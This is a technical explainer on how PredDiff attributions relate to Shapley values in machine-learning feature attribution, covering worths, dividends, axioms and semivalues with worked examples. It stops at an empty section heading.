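# How PredDiff attributions relate to Shapley values

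## What PredDiff and Shapley values compute

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. The model takes several inputs, called features, and returns a number, such as a price or the probability of a disease. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to that number. The scores apply only to that prediction, so a patient with a different history gets different scores from the same model. Global methods instead rank features over a whole dataset.

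PredDiff (short for prediction difference analysis) and the Shapley value are two ways of computing such scores. PredDiff removes one feature, keeps all the others, and measures how much the prediction changes. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its players. For a model, it averages the effects of learning a feature's value when none, some, or all of the other features are already known. Both methods treat the model as a black box, so they require only the ability to run it on chosen inputs.

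*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places PredDiff and SHAP, a widely used method built on the Shapley value, in a family of 26 explanation methods that all simulate the removal of features. Each method is defined by how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it condenses the results into an explanation. PredDiff and SHAP both analyse the prediction itself and can remove features in the same way, but they always condense the results differently.

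### Taking a feature away from a trained model

Here f is the model, x is the instance with feature values x₁ to xₙ, and N is the set of all n features. A trained model takes n arguments, and most models don't allow any of them to be left blank. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who introduced PredDiff in 2008, proposed three ways around this, which *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reviews. The first is to mark the value as unknown, but few classifiers accept that. The second is to retrain the model without the feature, which is hardly feasible for a deep network that classifies images. Retraining also produces a different model, which may rely on a substitute feature that the original ignored. The third is to keep the model as it is and simulate the absence of the feature.

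The crudest way to simulate a missing feature is to replace its value with a fixed one, such as zero or a grey patch. The model still processes the replacement as an actual value, so a price model given zero for a flat's unknown floor area returns a prediction that depends on how the model happens to behave at that unrealistic input. Marginalisation instead runs the model on the values the feature could have taken and averages the predictions, giving more weight to likelier values.

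In practice, a procedure called an imputer draws a fixed number of replacements, and the mean prediction over these draws estimates the average over all possible values. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) point out in *PredDiff* that occlusion, the popular technique of covering part of an input, amounts to PredDiff with a single draw.

### The worth of a set of features

Both methods need predictions with features missing, and the Shapley value needs them with many features missing at once. The worth v(S) of a set S supplies these: it is the expected prediction given the values of the features in S and no others. The definition leaves open which distribution the missing features follow. In the conditional version they follow the conditional distribution, that is, their distribution among cases that share the known values:

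$$v(S) = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z \mid x_S)\, dz$$

Here x_S stands for the known values, which stay fixed, and z runs over the possible values of the features outside S. The marginal version draws the missing features from their marginal distribution, which ignores the known ones:

$$v(S) = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z)\, dz$$

The literature on Shapley values often calls the conditional version observational and the marginal version interventional. In both versions, v(N) is the prediction f(x), with all features known, and v(∅) is the average prediction over the data, with none known. Shapley values divide the difference, v(N) − v(∅), among the features.

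A small price model shows where the numbers come from. The model estimates the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its size and its location:

| | Outlying | Central |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 70 | 70 |
| **Large** | 90 | 170 |

The flat in question is large and central, so the prediction is 170. Suppose that half of all flats are large, half are central, and the two features are independent. Then:

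- with neither feature known, the worth is the average of all four cells, 100;
- with only the size known, it is the average of 90 and 170, which is 130;
- with only the location known, it is the average of 70 and 170, which is 120;
- with both known, it is 170.

Because size and location are independent here, the conditional and marginal versions give the same four numbers. If four in five large flats were central, the conditional worth of size alone would rise to 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 90 = 154. The marginal worth would stay at 130, because it would still be calculated as if half of large flats were in the outskirts. When features depend more strongly on each other, the marginal version can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 30-square-metre flat with eight rooms. Inputs so unlike the data are called off-manifold.

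Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), the choice of distribution changes attributions qualitatively as well as in size. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) endorses the rule that every paper with Shapley attributions should name the version it computes. The conditional and marginal versions are easy to confuse even within one method. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but then simplify the computation by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional worth into the marginal one.

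### From worths to scores

The PredDiff relevance of feature j is the prediction minus the worth of everything except j:

$$PD_j = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})$$

A positive relevance means that the prediction is higher with the value of j than it would be, on average, without it. In a classifier, a feature with positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and one with negative relevance counts as evidence against it. The same subtraction gives the relevance of a group of features when they are removed together. For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues subtract log probabilities instead of probabilities, but they still compare the prediction using all features with the prediction using all but the removed ones.

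The Shapley value of feature j uses many more comparisons:

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracketed term is the change in worth when j is added to S. With 20 features, the sum has 524,288 terms for each j.

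The factorials in the formula count the orders in which features can be added. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes going from knowing none of the feature values to knowing all of them by adding one at a time in a particular order. There are n! possible orders. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before j, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 features can be arranged in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. The weight in the formula is the product of these two numbers divided by n!, which is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in worth when j is added, taken over all orders.

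With three features, for example, j comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When j comes second, either of the other two features can come before it, so each of those two single-feature sets gets a weight of one sixth. Every position of j has the same total weight, but there are more sets of medium size to share it, so each of them gets a smaller weight.

Neither formula refers to the model directly. *Shapley Sets* (2023) distinguishes three functions that are easily confused: the model, the set function (here the worth), and the Shapley value as a rule applied to the set function. The model and the removal method determine the worths, and the Shapley value is computed from the worths alone. PredDiff is another rule that takes the same input, so the two can be compared using only a list of four worths.

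### The price model by hand

For the large central flat, those numbers are 100, 130, 120 and 170. PredDiff uses only the last three. Without the size, the expected price falls from 170 to 120, so size has a relevance of 50. Without the location, it falls to 130, so location has a relevance of 40.

Two features can arrive in two orders, and the Shapley value averages over both:

| Order | Change when size arrives | Change when location arrives |
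|---|---|---|
| Size, then location | 130 − 100 = 30 | 170 − 130 = 40 |
| Location, then size | 170 − 120 = 50 | 120 − 100 = 20 |
| **Average** | **40** | **30** |

The flat costs 70 more than the average flat. The Shapley values, 40 and 30, add up to 70 because in each order the two changes together take the price from 100 to 170. Every row of the table therefore sums to 70, and so does the average of the rows. The PredDiff relevances, by contrast, add up to 90.

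The second sum is correct. Knowing only the size raises the expected price by 30, and knowing only the location raises it by 20. Knowing both raises it by 70. The remaining 20 arises because, in this model, a central location adds value only to large flats. Removing either feature loses all of that 20, so both relevances include it. The relevance of 50 for size is how much the estimate would drop if the listing left out the flat's size, but it is the wrong figure to use for size when splitting the 70 between size and location.

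### How the two methods developed

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published the one-at-a-time method in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*. Their definition averages over the conditional distribution of the removed feature. Modelling that distribution is hard when there are many features, so in practice they approximated it with the feature's marginal distribution. Lemaire and colleagues proposed the same basic approach in the same year.

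In 2009 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, now with Erik Štrumbelj, published a method that measures how the prediction changes across all subsets of features, because removing a single feature can leave the prediction unchanged when another feature duplicates its information. They obtained the prediction for each subset by retraining the classifier on it. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) dropped the retraining and averaged the original classifier's predictions over replacement values, treating all possible values as equally likely. This uniform distribution is a third choice, alongside the conditional and the marginal. They also proved that the resulting scores are the Shapley values of a cooperative game in which the features are the players and the change in the prediction is the total to divide among them. Since the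 number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, they estimated the scores by sampling.

The R package *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* includes both the 2008 method, called EXPLAIN, and the 2010 method, called IME. According to the package's description, EXPLAIN is fast but might miss what the model expresses redundantly, while IME is slower because it samples from all subsets.

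Zintgraf and colleagues applied PredDiff to images. They removed square patches, typically ten pixels wide, instead of single pixels, because a network would probably be fairly robust to losing one pixel and because neighbouring pixels largely predict each other. They drew each patch's replacement from a distribution conditioned on a slightly larger surrounding patch. They slid the patch across the image and gave each pixel the average score of all the patches that had covered it. In a photograph that a network classified as a cockatoo, the method scored the bird's facial features as evidence for the class and parts of its body as evidence against it. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the body supported the runner-up class, white wolf. They also applied the method to brain scans of patients with HIV.

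In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) built on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work and argued that several other explanation techniques approximate the same quantity, which they called expectation Shapley values. In 2017, they renamed it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They also expressed six existing methods in one form, in which a base value plus one score per feature approximates the prediction, and introduced faster ways to estimate the scores.

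For some years, research on PredDiff and Shapley values developed with little direct comparison. Covert and colleagues catalogued both methods together, and Blücher and colleagues then compared the two formalisms directly in a 2022 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*. They added an interaction measure to PredDiff, examined how both methods behave for regression and classification, and showed that under the conditional worth, a PredDiff relevance is one of the terms in the Shapley sum.

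## PredDiff as one term of the Shapley sum

In the Shapley formula for feature j, the largest set S contains all the other features. For this set, the bracket becomes

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) = PD_j$$

The PredDiff relevance is therefore the change in worth when j arrives last. Blücher and colleagues call it the first Shapley term, which fits if one counts down from the full set, but it is the last term in order of arrival.

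With |S| = n − 1, the factorials give the term a weight of (n − 1)!·0!/n! = 1/n, the share of orders in which j comes last. Separating it from the rest of the sum gives

$$\varphi_j = \frac{1}{n}\,PD_j + \sum_{S \subsetneq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For the size of the flat in the price model, this is 50/2 + 30/2 = 40.

In a model with 20 features, the PredDiff term has only 5% of the total weight, but the other 95% is spread over 524,287 terms. The term for a set of nine features has a weight of one in 1,847,560, so the terms for all 92,378 sets of that size together weigh as much as the PredDiff term. The only other term with a 5% weight is the one for the empty set, which is the change when feature j is added first.

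The identity holds for any worths, as long as both methods use the same ones. Blücher and colleagues state it for the conditional distribution and warn that switching the Shapley value to the marginal distribution would break it. That is true if PredDiff stays conditional, but the identity holds again if PredDiff also draws its replacements from the marginal distribution. In the version of the price model where four in five large flats are central, location has a conditional relevance of 170 − 154 = 16, which is a term of the conditional Shapley sum, and a marginal relevance of 170 − 130 = 40, which is a term of the marginal sum.

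### The same worths, summarised differently

According to Covert and colleagues, PredDiff summarizes each feature's influence by removing that feature individually, while SHAP uses the Shapley value. They list PredDiff as removing features with the conditional distribution and SHAP as using either the conditional or the marginal distribution, so the two methods can share the removal step.

Other methods combine these choices differently. Occlusion uses the same summary as PredDiff but replaces features with zeros. The 2009 method of Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja uses the same summary as SHAP but relies on retraining. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices. PredDiff and SHAP heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore disagree because of their imputers, their summaries, or both. To isolate the effect of the summary, the following derivations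 assume that both methods use the same worths.

A model with n features has 2ⁿ worths. The Shapley value uses all of them, while PredDiff uses only v(N) and the n worths with one feature missing. Suppose small flats in the outskirts cost 30 instead of 70. The average price then falls from 100 to 90, and the other three worths stay the same. The PredDiff relevances of the large central flat are still 50 for size and 40 for location, but its Shapley values rise from 40 and 30 to 45 and 35, because the flat is now 80 above the average.

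### Dividends

To see exactly how the two summaries differ, it helps to break the worths into smaller pieces. The dividend d(T) is the part of the worth that appears only when all the features in T are known together. For the empty set it is simply v(∅). For any other set it is what remains of the worth after subtracting the dividends of all smaller sets inside it:

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{L \subsetneq T} d(L)$$

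In the price model, d(∅) is 100, the average price. The dividend of size is 130 − 100 = 30, and the dividend of location is 120 − 100 = 20. The dividend of the pair is 170 − 100 − 30 − 20 = 20, the extra value a central location adds to a large flat.

Working through the definition from small sets to large ones gives a direct formula with alternating signs:

$$d(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

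For a pair, this is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Dividends can be negative, for instance when two features largely repeat each other and the second adds little to the first. Adding up the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set, gives back the worth:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d(T)$$

The economist John Harsanyi used dividends in a 1963 paper on bargaining, and mathematicians know the same quantity as the Möbius transform. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) links dividends to functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), a statistical technique for writing a model as the sum of a constant, a function of each single feature, a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all n features. The dividend of T is the value of the function for T at the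 instance being explained.

### Both scores as sums of dividends

The PredDiff formula follows in one step. The worth v(N) is the sum of all dividends, and v(N∖{j}) is the sum of those whose sets do not contain j. Subtracting leaves the dividends of the sets that do:

$$PD_j = \sum_{T \ni j} d(T)$$

For the Shapley value, consider one order of arrival. When j arrives after the features in S, the worth rises by the dividends of those sets that contain j and whose other members are all in S. Each dividend therefore enters the worth when the last member of its set arrives, and it counts towards that member's change. Over all orders, each of the |T| members of T is last among them equally often, so each gets an equal share of the dividend on average:

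$$\varphi_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

This is a standard result in game theory, and Fumagalli and colleagues also rely on it. The Shapley value for size is 30 + 20/2 = 40, and its PredDiff attribution is 30 + 20 = 50.

Only one feature can come last in a given order, so an order never counts a dividend twice. PredDiff puts each feature last in turn and takes one change from each of n different orders. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives an example in which the model multiplies three features that are almost always 0, and all three equal 1 in the instance. If the features are added in a fixed order, the third gets a score of practically 1 and the others get practically nothing. The Shapley value averages over the six orders and gives each feature a third. PredDiff gives each feature the score it gets when added last, so the scores total about 3.

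Subtracting the two formulas gives the gap for a single feature:

$$PD_j - \varphi_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \left(1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\right) d(T)$$

A feature's own dividend cancels out. What remains is half of every pair's dividend, two thirds of every triple's, and close to all of the dividend of a very large set. For the totals, PredDiff counts the dividend of T once for each of its members, |T| times in all, and the Shapley values count it once. The PredDiff total therefore exceeds the Shapley total by

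$$\sum_{j} PD_j - \sum_{j} \varphi_j = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} (|T| - 1)\, d(T)$$

In the price model, only the pair contributes, and its dividend of 20 accounts for the difference between 90 and 70. If the dividends of larger sets are mostly negative, the relevances add up to less than the Shapley values.

The double counting disappears when PredDiff removes several features as a group. The group's relevance is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain at least one of the group's features, each counted once. Removing size and location together gives a relevance of 70, while their separate relevances of 50 and 40 add up to 90.

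If no dividend involving j is negative, PD_j is at least φ_j and at most n times φ_j, because PredDiff gives each of these dividends a weight of 1 and the Shapley value gives each a weight between 1/n and 1. The two methods can still rank features differently. Suppose feature A has a dividend of 2, features B, C and D have a joint dividend of 3, and all other dividends are zero. Both methods give A a score of 2, but B, C and D score 3 each under PredDiff and 1 each under the Shapley value, so A moves from last to first.

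When a feature has both positive and negative dividends, its PredDiff relevance and Shapley value can have opposite signs. If a feature has a dividend of −3 of its own and a dividend of 4 with one partner, its PredDiff relevance is −3 + 4 = 1 and its Shapley value is −3 + 4/2 = −1. Learning this feature last raises the prediction by 1, while learning it first lowers the prediction by 3. Both signs are correct, but a reader who takes both scores as "evidence for" or "evidence against" would get opposite explanations of the same prediction.

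### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues classify attribution methods by how much they include of the dividends of larger feature sets. The pure effect of a feature is the change when it is added first, v({j}) − v(∅), which equals its own dividend alone. The full effect is the change when the feature is added last, which includes the whole of every dividend involving it. The Shapley value is the partial effect, since it splits each dividend equally among the features in the set. PredDiff measures the full effect using the conditional distribution, and occlusion measures it using a fixed replacement value.

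One of their examples uses the function

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

with three independent features that follow a standard normal distribution. Each feature then has a mean of zero, so a term such as x₁x₂ averages to zero whenever one of its features is unknown. It contributes to the worth only when both are known, which means that every term of the function is the dividend of the features in it. At the point (1, 1, 1), all five terms equal 1, the prediction is 5, and the average prediction is 0. The weights that Fumagalli and colleagues give for the three effects lead to these scores:

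| | Pure effect | Shapley value | PredDiff relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| **x₂** | 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| **x₃** | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **Total** | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The PredDiff total is 3 too high because it counts the pair one extra time and the triple two extra times. The total of the pure effects is 2 too low because it leaves out both.

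The direction of the gap depends on the instance as well as the model. At (1, 1, −1) the prediction is 1, and the dividend of the triple is −1. The relevance of x₁ falls to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, below its Shapley value of 1 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 7/6. The three relevances, 1, 1 and −2, add up to 0, while the Shapley values still add up to 1.

Fumagalli and colleagues also compared the effects on a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of about 0.81, against a baseline of about 0.54. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its full effect and Shapley value were both positive. The researchers explained the change of sign by the word's interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", since "but" can reverse a negative judgement expressed by other words.

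### When the scores coincide

The two scores of a feature are equal exactly when its gap is zero. The simplest case is an additive model with independent features, where the prediction is a sum of separate functions of single features. Learning the value of j then changes the worth by the same amount whatever else is known. All the terms in the Shapley sum are equal, and their average is the same as the last one. For a linear model with coefficients β, Blücher and colleagues find that both methods give

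$$PD_j = \varphi_j = \beta_j\,\bigl(x_j - E[X_j]\bigr)$$

where E[X_j] is the mean of feature j. If the features are correlated, the conditional worths can have dividends for pairs even in a linear model, so additivity is no longer enough. The marginal worths of an additive model never do.

PredDiff and Shapley values always agree for an additive model, but they can also agree for other models, because the weighted dividends of larger sets can cancel. In the three-feature example, the gap between the two scores for x₁ is half the pair's dividend plus two thirds of the triple's. At the point (1, 1, −3/4), these two terms are 1/2 and −1/2, so both methods give x₁ a score of 5/4 despite its two interactions. The same holds for x₂, but x₃ gets −3/2 from PredDiff and −1 from the Shapley value.

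Cancellation can even cover all the features at once. Take independent features with means of zero and the model

$$f(x) = 2x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_3 - 3x_1x_2x_3$$

At (1, 1, 1), every feature has a PredDiff relevance of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and a Shapley value of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The scores match and add up to the prediction of 3, even though the model has no additive part. At (2, 1, 1), the PredDiff relevance of x₂ is 0, but its Shapley value is 1. With only two features, the gap between the scores is half of a single dividend, so there is no other term to cancel it.

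Agreement on one instance is therefore weak evidence that a model has no interactions, but agreement on all of them is conclusive if the features are independent. The components of the functional ANOVA are then uncorrelated with one another and have means of zero, so the variance of the gap across instances is

$$\sum_{T \ni j,\ |T| \ge 2} \left(1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\right)^2 \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f_T(X)\bigr)$$

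where f_T is the component for T. No term in this sum can be negative. If the gap is zero on practically every instance, every component that combines j with other features must be zero as well.

The opposite extreme is a model that multiplies its n features, which are again independent with means of zero. The expected product is zero as soon as one feature is unknown, so only the full set has a dividend, which equals the prediction. PredDiff gives each feature the whole dividend and the Shapley value gives each feature 1/n of it, so PredDiff is n times the Shapley value. Blücher and colleagues describe the two results as equal up to a global factor, which is n here. In both methods, a feature with a value of 10 gets the same score as one with a value of 0.1. Blücher and colleagues disagree with an earlier critique of Shapley values that treated this as a flaw, because they see no simple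 way to divide a pure interaction effect among its features. The expected product is zero whichever feature is unknown, which supports their view.

The factor of n depends on the means being zero. For two independent features that each have a value of 3 and a mean of 1, the product is 9 and the average product is 1. Each feature has a dividend of 2, and the pair has a dividend of 4. Each feature's PredDiff attribution is 6 and its Shapley value is 4, so the ratio is 1.5 instead of 2.

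The same numbers reveal an error in the paper by Blücher and colleagues. Their equation 29 gives the relevance of a group S in a product model as

$$\prod_{j \in S}\bigl(x_j - E[X_j]\bigr) \prod_{k \notin S} x_k$$

This is correct for single features, and also for groups if all the means are zero. In general, the relevance of a group is

$$\Bigl(\prod_{j \in S} x_j - \prod_{j \in S} E[X_j]\Bigr) \prod_{k \notin S} x_k$$

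In the two-feature example, removing both features lowers the prediction from 9 to 1, so the relevance of the pair is 8. The printed formula gives 2 × 2 = 4. This is only the dividend of the pair and leaves out the 2 that each feature contributes on its own. The error does not affect the paper's single-feature results.

### From no information to full information

The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced a construction in 1972 that puts the pure effect, the Shapley value and PredDiff on a single scale. Suppose that each feature i is known with probability p_i, independently of the others. The expected worth is then a function of these n probabilities, called the multilinear extension:

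$$V(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - p_i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} d(T) \prod_{i \in T} p_i$$

The second form follows from the first because a dividend counts only if all the members of its set are known, which happens with probability equal to the product of their p_i. If size is known with probability p and location with probability q, the extension of the price model is V = 100 + 30p + 20q + 20pq.

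The derivative of V with respect to p_j is the expected change in worth when j joins a random set of the other features. If each of them is known with the same probability t, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_j}(t, \dots, t) = \sum_{T \ni j} d(T)\, t^{|T|-1}$$

At t = 0, with nothing else known, only the feature's own dividend remains, which is the pure effect. At t = 1, with everything else known, all the powers of t equal 1 and the sum is the PredDiff relevance. Since the average of t^(|T|−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/|T|, averaging the derivative over this range gives the Shapley value:

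$$PD_j = \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_j}(1, \dots, 1), \qquad \varphi_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial p_j}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

The points (t, …, t) form the diagonal of a cube whose corners are the sets of known features. For the size of the flat, the derivative along this diagonal is 30 + 20t, which rises from 30 to 50 and averages 40. For x₁ in the three-feature example, it is 1 + t + t², which rises to 3 at t = 1 and averages 11/6. For the feature whose two scores had opposite signs, it is −3 + 4t, which is negative for t below 3/4.

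The factorials in the Shapley formula also come from averaging over t. If each feature other than j is known independently with probability t, the probability that exactly the features in S are known is t^|S|(1 − t)^(n−1−|S|). The integral of this from 0 to 1 is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the Shapley weight of S. The Shapley value is therefore the expected effect of learning j when t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. PredDiff measures the same effect at t = 1, where all the other features are known, as they usually are when a deployed model makes a prediction.

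If no set of more than two features has a nonzero dividend, the derivative is linear in t, so its average is the midpoint of its two end values. The Shapley value is then halfway between the pure effect and the PredDiff relevance, and computing it takes only four worths per feature. Larger interactions make the derivative nonlinear, so the midpoint can differ from the Shapley value. For x₁ in the three-feature example, the midpoint is 2 and the Shapley value is 11/6.

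Two gradient methods from deep learning have the same relationship. Gradient × input multiplies the model's slope at the instance by the distance from a baseline input. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the instance. Fumagalli and colleagues show that gradient × input gives the full effect if a function is linear in each feature separately. V is linear in each probability, so gradient × input applied to V gives the PredDiff relevances when the baseline has all probabilities at 0 and the instance has them all at 1. Integrated gradients with the same baseline and instance gives the Shapley values.

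Applying these methods to the model itself generally gives different scores. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* uses the example of the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with missing features replaced by zero. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, and integrated gradients on the model gives 180 and 36. Both pairs add up to the prediction of 216. Removing one feature at a time gives 216 − 1 = 215 and 216 − 125 = 91. Gradient × input on the model gives 540 and 108, which add up to far more than the prediction because the method multiplies each term of the expanded polynomial by the feature's exponent in that term.

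## Which axioms each method satisfies

PredDiff and the Shapley value both turn a list of worths into one score per feature. Game theorists choose among such rules using axioms, which are conditions a rule should meet for every possible list of worths. The usual justification for Shapley values in machine learning is that no other rule meets a certain short set of axioms. PredDiff meets all of them except completeness.

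The axioms apply directly to the worths and only indirectly to the model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* points out that a feature the model never uses can still change the conditional worth. Blücher and colleagues note that two features with equal values and interchangeable roles in the model are guaranteed equal relevances only if they are also interchangeable in the data distribution. The proofs below take the worths as given.

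### Five axioms

A null player is a feature j that never changes the worth, so v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every set S. The null player axiom requires such a feature to score zero. PredDiff satisfies the axiom because PD_j is the change in worth for S = N∖{j}, which is zero for a null player. A feature can also score zero without being a null player. For example, a feature with a dividend of −4 on its own and 4 with a partner has a PredDiff relevance of zero, and a feature with −2 on its own and 4 with a partner has a Shapley value of zero.

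Symmetry requires two features i and j to get the same score if adding i to any set that contains neither changes its worth by the same amount as adding j. For the set of all the other features, this means that v(N∖{j}) = v(N∖{i}), and subtracting both sides from v(N) gives equal relevances.

Linearity means that adding two lists of worths adds their scores, and multiplying the worths by a constant multiplies the scores by the same constant. Any difference between two worths is linear, and so is any weighted average of such differences. For regression, the scores are also linear in the model, so a user can score each tree of a random forest separately and average the results. This isn't true for classifiers whose worths are logarithms of probabilities.

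Strong monotonicity compares one feature's scores under two lists of worths, v and w. If adding feature j changes the worth of every set by at least as much under v as under w, j's score must be at least as high under v. PredDiff also satisfies this axiom because its score is one of these changes. Lundberg and Lee apply a version of this condition, which they call consistency, to two models. A feature's score should not be lower in the second model if its effect there is at least as large whatever else is known.

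Completeness requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). PredDiff does not satisfy it, since its relevances in the price model add up to 90 instead of 70.

| Axiom | PredDiff | Shapley value | What decides the PredDiff result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Null player** | yes | yes | The last change is zero if all changes are |
| **Symmetry** | yes | yes | v(N∖{i}) = v(N∖{j}) |
| **Linearity** | yes | yes | A difference of two worths is linear |
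| **Strong monotonicity** | yes | yes | The score is one of the changes compared |
| **Completeness** | no | yes | Dividends of larger sets count several times |

### Probabilistic values and semivalues

Rules that drop completeness have a literature of their own, which includes *Probabilistic Values for Games* (Dubey and Weber, 1977). Robert Weber later worked out what each axiom contributes, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) summarises his results. Linearity alone means that each score is a sum of worths multiplied by constants. Two more axioms restrict the constants. The dummy axiom extends the null player axiom: a feature that changes every worth by the same amount must get exactly that amount. Monotonicity, a weaker relative of strong monotonicity, rules out negative scores if learning a feature never lowers the worth. Together, the three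 axioms leave only rules of the form

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} p_j(S)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad p_j(S) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_S p_j(S) = 1$$

Weber called these rules probabilistic values because we can interpret p_j(S) as the probability that exactly the features in S are known when we add j. PredDiff is the probabilistic value that assigns probability 1 to S = N∖{j}.

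Adding symmetry makes the weight of a set depend only on its size, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) also notes. The remaining rules are the semivalues, which Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) characterised in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. Let A_k be the average change in worth when j joins a set of k other features. Every semivalue is a weighted average of A₀ to A_{n−1}, with the same weights q₀ to q_{n−1} for every feature. PredDiff gives all the weight to A_{n−1}, while the Shapley value gives each A_k a weight of 1/n. For x₁ in the three-feature example from the previous section, A₀ is 1, A₁ is 3/2 and A₂ is 3. The PredDiff relevance is therefore 3, and the Shapley value is the average of the three, 11/6.

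The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies completeness. If the worth is 1 when more than k features are known and 0 otherwise, a feature changes it only by joining exactly k others. Every feature therefore scores q_k, and the total is n × q_k. Completeness requires a total of 1, so q_k must be 1/n. This holds for every k, which gives the weights of the Shapley value.

Dubey and colleagues also considered semivalues that apply to any number of features. Each one averages the derivative of the multilinear extension along the diagonal, weighted by a probability distribution over the position t on the diagonal. PredDiff and the Shapley value both belong to this family. Adding a null player doesn't change the other features' scores under any of these semivalues.

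An analysis of continuity shows a practical difference between the two methods. If the worth never falls as features become known, the Shapley values are all non-negative and add up to the total rise in worth. PredDiff has no comparable limit that holds for every number of features. If the worth rises from 0 to 1 only when all 100 features of a model are known, the PredDiff relevances add up to 100.

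Completeness is also possible without symmetry. Weber proved that a probabilistic value is complete exactly when it averages the changes over orders of arrival, with some probability for each order. PredDiff does not fit this description, because every feature would have to come last with probability 1, and each order has only one last feature. The asymmetric Shapley value of Frye and colleagues does fit. It can, for instance, use only orders in which causes come before their effects. Its scores still add up to the right total, but two features that change every coalition's worth equally can get different scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses this value.

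### Young's theorem

Linearity is the most questioned of Shapley's axioms. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that describes its additive part as "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than the other axioms, since it isn't clear what the sum of two games means. To show how much depends on additivity, they construct a rule without it that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among all other features. This rule satisfies the null player axiom, symmetry and completeness. In the price model, it gives size and location 35 each. In a linear model, it ignores the coefficients except to give zero to features with no effect. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores in additive models, but they object that Shapley values are as uninformative as this rule for a product of centred features, where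 all features get the same score.

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that the linearity axiom is unnecessary, because the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, completeness and strong monotonicity. The working paper assumes that two separate groups are worth at least as much together as apart, which is often false for redundant features. The proof doesn't need this assumption if it uses dividends.

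Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, means that a feature's score can depend only on the changes it makes to the worths. The proof then proceeds by induction on the number of non-empty sets with a nonzero dividend:

1. If there are no such sets, all features are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give each of them zero.
2. Otherwise, take a feature that is missing from at least one of these sets. Deleting that set's dividend alters none of the feature's changes, so its score stays the same. With one dividend fewer, the score is already known to be the Shapley value.
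3. Any remaining features belong to every set with a nonzero dividend and are therefore interchangeable. They share what is left of the total equally, which again gives them their Shapley values.

Linearity follows from Young's three axioms, but only because completeness is one of them. Symmetry and strong monotonicity alone also allow nonlinear rules, such as scoring each feature by the largest change it makes when added to any set. In the price model, this rule gives 50 and 40, the same as PredDiff. Young's axioms therefore determine the Shapley value without assuming linearity, whereas distinguishing PredDiff from such alternatives requires linearity or something like it.

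### Two repairs of the total

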